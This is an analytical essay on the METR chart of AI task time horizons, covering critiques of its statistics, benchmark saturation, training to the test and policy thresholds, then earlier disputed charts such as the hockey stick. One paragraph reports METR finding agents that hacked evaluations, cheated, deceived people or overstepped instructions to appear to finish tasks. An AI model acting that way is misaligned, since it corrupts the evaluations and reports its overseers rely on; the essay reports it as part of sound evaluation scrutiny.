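AI companies train their systems on enormous amounts of internet text, so a system may have seen the answer to a public task. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the original study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. If newer systems had memorized more of these answers than older ones, the chart's slope would be too steep.

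In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated the time horizons without the public tasks. Most systems' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That drop came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the system had memorized them. The system also does unusually well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a time horizon.

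Barry's test addresses most of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. He removed the roughly 15 percent of tasks whose statements and solutions are public. That is a smaller share than Witkin's count suggests, so some tasks with answers online may have stayed in.

### A flat stretch in the middle

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a statistical method used in school and university testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. They related human time to difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, instead of a straight line.

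The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether their curve was better or merely more flexible by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era systems with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals, but the methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

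The paper explicitly does not challenge the exponential growth. Its estimates of each system's ability, plotted without converting them into human time and then rescaled, match METR's published time horizons almost exactly. METR may therefore have measured AI ability on its tasks fairly well but attached slightly wrong times to it.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general version of this criticism in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no known unit of AI capability is constant in this way, so Lewis concludes that nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This is a good objection to Bengio's statement in TIME that AI capabilities have been growing exponentially. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that the length of the METR tasks AI can complete has doubled at a steady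 rate, because task length is measured in hours, which are equal units.

### The newest time horizons are the least certain

Barry wrote his note after METR found a mistake in its own calculation. The software had included a term that made every success curve slightly too flat. Correcting it on March 3, 2026, lowered recent systems' 50% time horizons by up to 20 percent. Barry then looked for other choices that might matter as much, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at that point:

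| Calculation | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The nine-hour figure looks paradoxical because better results produce a shorter time horizon. Under METR's formula, a strong system should almost never fail a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and keep it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, so the 50% time horizon shrinks while the 80% time horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

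Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the success curve. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and two at 80 percent. Results for other systems varied less. A comment under *how to game the metr plot*, a 2025 forum post by the user shash42, says that many different curves fit the results and that the trend is exponential with all sorts of them.

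The human completion times are noisy. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of METR's expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest rank there partly because their times happened to be too high, so they are probably shorter than METR thinks. Barry estimated the effect on time horizons by adding more noise to the data, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. He puts little weight on the exact result and can't rule out any reduction in the horizons between zero and 60 percent.

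Even the lowest value in the table is within the uncertainty METR had already reported. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is a drop of 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. The noise correction makes little difference to the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so applying it would also make the last part of the trend somewhat less steep.

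These results undermine arguments that rest on a single point on the chart, and the score differences that companies compete over are often noise. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new system is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

### Extending the line

The criticisms so far concern the past, but Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), asked what the same data imply about the future. He also used item-response theory, but he let AI ability grow along four paths. On a straight path, time horizons double at a constant rate, every 4.3 months in his estimate. On a quadratic path, each doubling takes less time than the last. A power law can curve up or down, and here it curved up. On the fourth path, ability levels off.

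All four fitted the data about equally well. They led to very different forecasts for when AI systems would succeed half of the time on tasks that take a person a month, or 125 years, a threshold that Moss associates with forecasts of fully automated coding:

| Growth path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
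| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter familiar with METR's work replied that the data go back to 2019, and that the more exotic paths would probably fit the early years badly. When Moss included the older systems, the paths still fitted about equally well, so his main argument survives the reply, although none of the paths fitted a visible bend in the trend around 2024 well. He also thinks his date ranges are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact.

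The three rising paths reach a month of work within ten months of each other, so the choice between them matters much more for distant forecasts than for near ones. Leveling off would stop the trend altogether, but events since Moss collected his data give some evidence against it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate for it was already about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. In November, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, Newsroom America reported.

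Forecasts that assume accelerating growth are especially fragile. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be.

Longer tasks may also be difficult in new ways. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should continue beyond METR's 30-hour limit. Some analysts had read the success curve as a sign that AI agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, which would make long projects more likely to succeed.

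Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. In four experiments with two AI models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the instructions accounted for much of the effect. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles the same steps in a long task.

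### A dispute about 80 percent

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random from all one-hour tasks. The second standard is tougher, because a few very hard tasks lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

Moss originally thought METR used the first meaning. METR's side replied that its simple curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, including hard ones, and so comes closer to the second. Moss withdrew that part of the criticism but kept his own estimates. METR estimated 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes under the first meaning and five under the second.

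A statistician who does some work with METR built a similar model and got 80% time horizons twice as long as METR's. One likely reason is that Moss included tasks whose human completion times were only estimated, which adds noise and makes tasks of the same length look more varied. So the size and even the direction of the error remain unsettled. Moss notes that his correction would shift his forecasts by little more than a year. The correction matters more to an employer who wants to know what AI can do reliably today.

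### What do the tasks represent?

Witkin also complains that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. In the original study, no AI system succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. This result got little publicity, and he thinks it should have been the headline. But it describes systems from early 2025 and earlier, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates on the messier tasks, though lower, followed a similar, though noisier, upward trend.

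METR has since found more reasons for caution. In a March 2026 research note on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, it reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

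Time horizons also vary widely by field. Kwa writes in a note for METR that they are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. He puts an AI system's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also admits that he can't explain a result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming, in which a task's price had no relation to the AI system's chance of success, even though price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours.

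*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about the work that their employees actually give to AI. At 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold error in the level is about five doublings, or about 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. More seriously, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is right and continues, the growth rate in METR's chart does not apply to real work.

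This criticism could do the most damage, but its evidence is still thin, covering four months at one company. Naam also compared the internal figures with time horizons he had converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than with ones METR had measured. Any error in the conversion therefore affects the comparison. And employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

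### Which policy claims the criticisms reach

Of the four claims that a policy can require, the criticisms reach all but the claim about harm, though to very different degrees:

| Criticism | Rising at all | Rising at a given rate | Given level by a certain date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or too slow human testers | No | Only if the error varies with task length | Yes, usually by months, at most by two or three years |
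| Public solutions | No | Little, on the evidence so far | By a few months for the newest systems |
| Flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes | No | Equal growth may not mean equal progress | Little, for current systems |
| Noise and choice of success curve | No | Slightly, for recent years | By about five months |
| Several possible growth paths | No | The future rate, not the past one | Yes, severely for distant dates |
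| Unrealistic tasks | Not for software | Yes, if Naam's data hold up | Yes, for real work |

Even Witkin, in the comments on his article at Transformer, called the chart decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering. He added that everyone already knew this, and that the chart shouldn't change anyone's mind at all. The reanalyses don't support a verdict that harsh, because they repeatedly produce nearly the same doubling time on METR's tasks. A government that wants to set up a testing institute because AI is improving could still do so even if it accepted his whole critique.

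Sanders's complaint that Congress is falling behind still holds for software benchmarks under most of these criticisms, since even a ten-month doubling time would outpace most legislation. Whether it holds for ordinary work depends on Naam's comparison and on better data of that type. Moss's result leaves little statistical support for Bengio's timeline of human-level AI within five years or Sequoia's of a century of expert work by 2037. Measuring the human times more carefully would not fix this, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of growth path.

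The chart never supported the claim about harm, so none of these attacks affect it. But the criticisms of realism do weaken one common argument for that claim. Someone who argues that AI will displace workers once its time horizon reaches a month has to show that a month on METR's tasks resembles a month in a job.

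## How does the chart lose force without being refuted?

No critic has overturned METR's main finding that, on its own set of tasks, the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially. But a correct chart can still stop persuading people. AI systems may become too capable for its tasks to measure, the figures people quote from it go out of date, and developers may train their systems on the type of work it measures.

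### Too few hard tasks

A test is saturated when AI systems solve so much of it that it can no longer measure them well. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Since 2024, the leading systems have scored between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a system can't legitimately score much higher, and AI companies have stopped reporting their results on it.

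Saturation on MMLU looks as if progress has stopped, but on METR's chart it can look like a sudden leap. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and to find it METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it completes. If the system completes most of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. The estimates keep rising, while the intervals around them widen, mostly upward.

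METR's tasks provide little evidence for telling the strongest systems apart. With b = 0.6 in the formula for the success curve, as in the earlier worked example, a system with a 20-hour time horizon would complete 69 percent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour time horizon would complete 85 percent. On 19 such tasks, that is about 13 successes against 16, a difference that luck could easily produce. This matters less for weaker systems, because METR has many other tasks on which a threefold difference in time horizon would show.

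Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. In an article meant to alarm its readers, the newsletter Natural 20 pointed out that the upper limit was more than two working weeks. But the limit was so high mainly because METR had too few tasks that the system couldn't do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably.

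METR's correction in March lowered the estimate to 12 hours and the interval to between 5.3 and 66 hours. The ends of that interval are still 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at the recent rate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

METR anticipated the problem, and its January revision roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. This reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but three weeks later the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was almost seven times the estimate. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it now needed much longer ones.

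Timing people on long tasks is hard. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Three successful attempts would cost at least $24,000, and people often fail, which would add to the total. Recruiting may be a bigger problem than money, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for several weeks to take part.

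On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is the last entry in its update log. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent systems without a time horizon, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in. But it also skips some releases, so a missing point doesn't necessarily mean a system was too strong to measure. People who wanted figures for newer systems had to convert them from other indicators, as Naam did, which introduces further errors.

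### The doubling time goes out of date

People often reduce the chart to one number, the doubling time, and that number has changed a good deal. METR's paper gave seven months in March 2025. That August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a much shorter doubling time for that year, and METR's January revision produced similar or still shorter figures:

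| Published | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, METR | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | 2025 up to August | 135 days |
| January 2026, METR | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026, METR | Since 2024 | 89 days |

Most of the fall in the doubling time comes from the choice of starting year. Even on the original tasks, METR's estimate measured from 2024 was about 3.6 months, and the revised tasks shortened it further. Seven months is still about right as an average since 2019, but it is a poor guide to the next year because growth has sped up.

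Within about a year, progress had outpaced the chart's seven-month doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system when METR published the chart, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. A year of seven-month doublings would have raised that to 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above that.

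Cotra, an experienced forecaster, also made a forecast that looked much too low within weeks. The forecast was 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already higher than the somewhat less than 20 hours implied by the average growth since 2019.

Sanders and a Coast FM news report were both still using the seven-month figure on February 25, 2026. An opponent could have correctly objected that METR had published shorter estimates in January. Those estimates would have made Congress look even slower, but people who heard only that the senator's statistic was out of date might well have concluded that his speech had overstated the rate of progress rather than understated it.

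The doubling time quoted for the chart can also differ from the one in its source. In November, Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. It may have meant the January version, since the 2025 paper gave seven months. A reader who compares the article with an old speech finds two doubling times for what seems to be the same chart, and could reasonably suspect that somebody made one up.

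The recent acceleration may not all be real. Lee argued in April that the newest estimates were too noisy to tell whether it was. In its own analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration in three measures, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an accident of METR's tasks. But all three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically and where AI companies have deliberately concentrated their training.

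### Training to the test

A 2025 forum post about gaming the chart explained how a company could raise its AI system's time horizon without improving the system much in general. The best systems of that year had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had publicly described the HCAST tasks, and many of those in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could train its system on similar exercises that it wrote or bought. Success on one or two more tasks in that range would then raise the system's time horizon considerably.

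The post did not accuse any company of doing this on purpose. OpenAI openly trained its coding systems on these skills, but it had commercial reasons for that. The effect can also lower a model's estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours but on none of those between two and four hours, which pulled its estimate down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggested that Anthropic had limited cybersecurity training for safety reasons.

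The post also reproduced the exponential trend from each system's overall success rate, without looking at which tasks it had completed. That suggests a company can raise a system's time horizon without improving on the longest tasks, by getting it to complete more of the shorter ones.

The earlier test in which METR left out public tasks addresses only part of this. It would detect memorized answers, but training on similar problems would also improve an AI system's results on METR's private tasks. Such training isn't cheating, because a system that has practiced cybersecurity is better at cybersecurity, and the chart should show that. But it is a mistake to assume that the system has improved as much at work nobody trained it to do.

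There is good evidence that gaming did not produce the whole trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 all came out before the chart existed, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Results on computer programs outside METR's collection are further evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could already do this for programs that would take people weeks.

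The evidence on the recent acceleration is more favorable to the critics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that systems take without outside tools. This may be because companies had not focused their recent training on that setup, although a year of earlier data is too little to rule out an acceleration. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported in November that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The gap does not prove that training to the test is responsible, because it would also appear if the employees' tasks were harder.

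AI systems can also get a better score by cheating. METR found that in some of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR's reviewers look for this and correct the scores. But if one long task can change a time horizon by hours, one cheat that the reviewers miss can do the same.

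### The November 2026 update

METR responded to these problems on November 20, and conceded in the title of its response that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Kinniment and colleagues concentrate on capabilities that matter for automating AI research and no longer rely on the time horizon alone. They add a new capability index, the MCI, with its own statistical model, and a set of robustness checks.

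The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America notes that the human times for the longer tasks are estimates. The new tasks relieve the shortage of hard problems but depend more on guesses about how long people would take. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that anyone adding longer tasks publish diagnostic plots with the time horizons, so that readers can judge whether human time still corresponds to difficulty for AI. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, and another on such diagnostics.

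The results depend heavily on the type of work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on programming. In one test, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the designs have improved. It describes designs by newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, as Newsroom America reported. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since they depend on people's opinions about quality rather than on a program that checks the answer.

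METR had already begun using a wider mix of tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and chose five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often skeptical of claims about AI, called the move toward more creative evaluations a welcome change but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed.

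The central question is whether progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work that it can't. Companies have improved their systems at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a system practices a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Success on longer programming tasks alone wouldn't answer the question. It might keep the line on the chart rising for years while the chart covered a shrinking share of the work people care about.

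### Revising a famous chart

A revision makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. In January, METR recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 systems, partly because some older ones were no longer available. It acknowledged that the new task collection measured a slightly different quantity. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which by itself moved the estimate on the same tasks from 122 minutes to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 94 minutes to 78 for o3. Both changes were well within the uncertainty intervals, and the choice of software made almost no difference for three systems tested on the revised tasks. But a hostile reader could still say that METR changed its tasks, software and results all at once.

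Keeping the original 170 tasks would have been worse, however, because the chart could not then distinguish between today's best systems at all. METR's openness about its mistakes has also earned it some goodwill. Naam, whose critique of the chart appeared a day after the November update, credited METR with understanding the gap between tests and real work and trying to close it, but still called the chart badly misleading.

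Revisions seem to strengthen METR's research but weaken the chart as a public symbol. Researchers can follow each version and see why a number changed, but most other people know the chart from a screenshot, which doesn't update. An advocate who promised a doubling every seven months, or a time horizon of 14.5 hours, has to explain the change every time METR improves its method, while one who said only that AI could do longer and longer software tasks has nothing to retract.

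### Rules tied to one number

When a law relies on the chart's estimates, a revision can change which systems the law covers. If a government had required an outside audit of every AI system with a time horizon above three hours, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5 in August 2025 without one, because METR's original estimate was 138 minutes. In January 2026, METR raised the estimate to 214 minutes. GPT-5 would then have come under the law five months after its release, though the system had not changed.

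With a 13-hour limit, the law would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20, when METR published its first estimate, but no longer on March 3, when METR corrected its calculation. A 40-hour limit would avoid that reversal only because METR cannot measure reliably at that level. The interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 includes 40 hours, so the model's developer and its critics could each claim that the data supported them.

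Lawmakers could specify in advance which version of the test counts and what happens when the interval includes the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 would need an audit if the law applied whenever the upper end of the interval exceeded 40 hours, but not if the lower end had to exceed it. The choice between these rules depends on whether an unnecessary audit or a missed danger would be worse, which better statistics can't settle. A legal limit would also give companies a reason to get low scores, while they now compete for high ones.

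Anthropic already has a rule of this type, although it uses the rate of progress and not the time horizon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its systems become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's work on that research must plausibly be the cause, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

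In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), reports its finding that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The threshold of two lies near the middle of that range, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded that it probably already had.

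The choice of comparison period matters here as much as it does for the doubling time. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2025, the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was higher than it would have been without AI. Progress in late 2026 would then be more than twice as fast as in an earlier period, which would strengthen the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

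Outsiders can't check the calculation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

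## What happened when earlier famous charts were attacked?

METR's chart is less than two years old, so we can't yet tell how policy arguments based on it would hold up in a long public dispute. Three older charts, of past temperatures, government debt and unemployment, went through such disputes. A fourth, OpenAI's 2018 chart of the computing power used to train AI systems, lost its authority with little dispute.

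### The hockey stick

Good thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from proxies, natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores that vary with the climate. In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined more than 100 proxies to reconstruct Northern Hemisphere temperatures back to 1400, and a year later they extended the curve to the year 1000. The extended curve slopes gently down for nine centuries and then rises steeply in the twentieth, like the shaft and blade of a hockey stick.

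Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999) acknowledged in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* that the early evidence was thin. Only 12 of their proxies covered the years before 1400, and the reconstruction failed its statistical checks without one of them, a summary of North American tree rings. Temperatures in the 11th and 12th centuries were too close to the 20th-century average for a firm comparison. Mann and his colleagues still concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in at least a millennium.

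The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, featured the curve prominently in its next report. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) repeated the claims about the 1990s and 1998 as "likely". It also listed much evidence that did not depend on tree rings. Thermometers showed 0.6°C of warming over the 20th century, tide gauges showed that sea level had risen by 10 to 20 centimeters, and northern spring and summer sea ice had shrunk by 10 to 15 percent since the 1950s. But the hockey stick became the famous picture, and Al Gore used it in his film.

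The most important criticism came from Stephen McIntyre, who worked for a mineral exploration company, and the economist Ross McKitrick. In their 2005 paper, *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, they examined how Mann's team had summarized the tree rings. The team used principal component analysis, which condenses many data series into a few weighted combinations and gives the most weight to series that vary a lot. Researchers normally subtract each series' average over the whole period first, but Mann's team subtracted only the average for 1902 to 1980.

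That choice makes some series seem to vary more than they do. Leaving aside a further rescaling step, the variance that the method sees is

apparent variance = s² + (m − c)²

where s is the standard deviation of the series, m is its long-run average, and c is the average that the researcher subtracts. In the usual method, c equals m and the second term disappears. If a series' 20th-century average is 1.6 standard deviations away from its long-run average, its apparent variance is 1 + 1.6², or 3.56 times the true value. A series without a 20th-century change gets no such boost. The method therefore favors series that already look like hockey sticks.

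McIntyre and McKitrick ran the method 10,000 times on random data with no trend. The main component had a hockey-stick shape more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent under the usual method. In the real data, 15 of the 70 North American sites accounted for 93 percent of the variance in that component. All 15 had bristlecone pines or their close relatives, and rising carbon dioxide may have made these trees grow faster regardless of temperature. Mann's team had noticed this in 1999 and tried to correct for it. McIntyre and McKitrick also concluded that the 15th-century part of the original 1998 curve was not statistically significant.

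The critics were right that the original method could make a hockey stick out of noise, but the data may also have contained a real one. The only way to find out was to redo the analysis correctly. *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"* (Huybers, 2005) did this for the North American tree rings. On the critics' own measure of how closely a curve resembles a hockey stick, the original method scored 1.6, the critics' version 0.3, and a standard version 0.8. The critics had skipped the usual step of putting all series on the same scale, which biased their result in the opposite direction. Huybers also found an error in their significance test, and correcting it removed their grounds for calling the 15th-century result insignificant. A plain average of the tree rings came out almost the same under all three methods.

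### Two official verdicts

By then the dispute had reached Congress. Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ed Whitfield, a subcommittee chairman, wrote to the three scientists asking for their computer code, data archives and a list of all the financial support for their research. Two reviews followed in 2006 and left very different impressions, largely because they addressed different questions.

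Barton's staff asked the statistician Edward Wegman whether the criticisms were valid. Wegman, Scott and Said called the criticisms "valid and compelling" in *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*, and wrote that Mann's analysis could not support the claims about the 1990s and 1998. They did not produce a corrected temperature curve, so their report couldn't show how much the mistake mattered.

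The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, asked how well researchers knew past temperatures at all. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) considered the other reconstructions and physical evidence too, and graded the claims separately:

| Claim about the late 20th century | The committee's confidence |
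|---|---|
| Warmer than any comparable period in 400 years | High |
| Warmer than any comparable period in 1,000 years | "Plausible" |
| The 1990s the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year in 1,000 years | Lower still |

The committee did not recommend the disputed method but found that it had little effect on the overall result, because reconstructions without it looked similar. It was more concerned about the heavy dependence on trees from one part of the western United States, and it judged that researchers had generally understated their uncertainty. The National Research Council also noted that temperature reconstructions were "not the primary evidence" that people were warming the climate. RealClimate, a website that Mann helped found, stressed this point, and the 2001 IPCC summary supports it.

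Opponents of climate policy preferred Wegman's verdict. Weeks after the council's report, The Wall Street Journal's *Hockey Stick Hokum* said there was no reason to believe that Mann or the graph was right, and the House committee put the editorial on its website. The graph was rhetorically fragile because a valid criticism of one step in the statistics was much easier to repeat than the council's findings that the broad conclusion was plausible and that the wider case for human influence was largely independent of it. Later that month, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the "implications for climate change assessments", at which Jay Gulledge of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change gave the testimony *Examining the "Hockey Stick" Controversy* (2006).

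### Later curves and the Kyoto Protocol

Researchers have since built many more reconstructions from more data. Anchukaitis and Smerdon (2022), in *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions*, conclude from them that the late 20th century was very likely warmer than any other period in the past thousand years or more, which is a stronger claim than the council's "plausible".

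The IPCC's 2007 and 2013 reports each considered more than a dozen curves and showed where they overlapped. In 2021 the IPCC returned to a single curve, which the PAGES 2k Consortium had produced by applying several statistical methods to 210 yearly proxy records. Anchukaitis and Smerdon call this an unnecessary step backward. Fewer than 30 of the records go back before the year 800, and a single curve does not show how much research groups disagree about the early centuries.

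The later curves are not fully independent of Mann's. The National Research Council pointed out that some reconstructions used the same datasets, especially for the period before 1600, for which data are scarce. Wegman and colleagues also questioned the researchers' independence, counting at least 43 in the field who had written papers with Mann. Shared data is the more serious concern, because a faulty tree-ring series affects every curve that includes it, while coauthors can still disagree. Retreating glaciers and temperatures in deep boreholes provide checks on recent centuries that don't depend on tree rings.

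Neither the hockey stick chart's fame nor the attack on it seems to have decided which countries joined the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries. Wegman and colleagues wrote that people took the 2001 IPCC report as a strong justification for the treaty. But governments had adopted it in December 1997, before the first hockey stick paper came out. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, when the chart's reputation was still intact. On February 16, 2005, four days after McIntyre and McKitrick published their critique, the treaty took effect in the countries that had ratified it.

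### The 90 percent debt threshold

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth with government debt in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of debt to GDP. Their bar chart showed average growth of around 3 to 4 percent a year in the three lower groups and −0.1 percent in the group where debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP.

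The paper came at an ideal time for people who wanted to cut government spending, because debts had soared after the 2008 financial crisis. In LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, the economist Robert Pollin lists Representative Paul Ryan, the British finance minister George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among those who cited it. Pollin is not neutral, since he co-wrote the attack on the paper, but he also quotes the economist Paul Krugman's view that it may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper.

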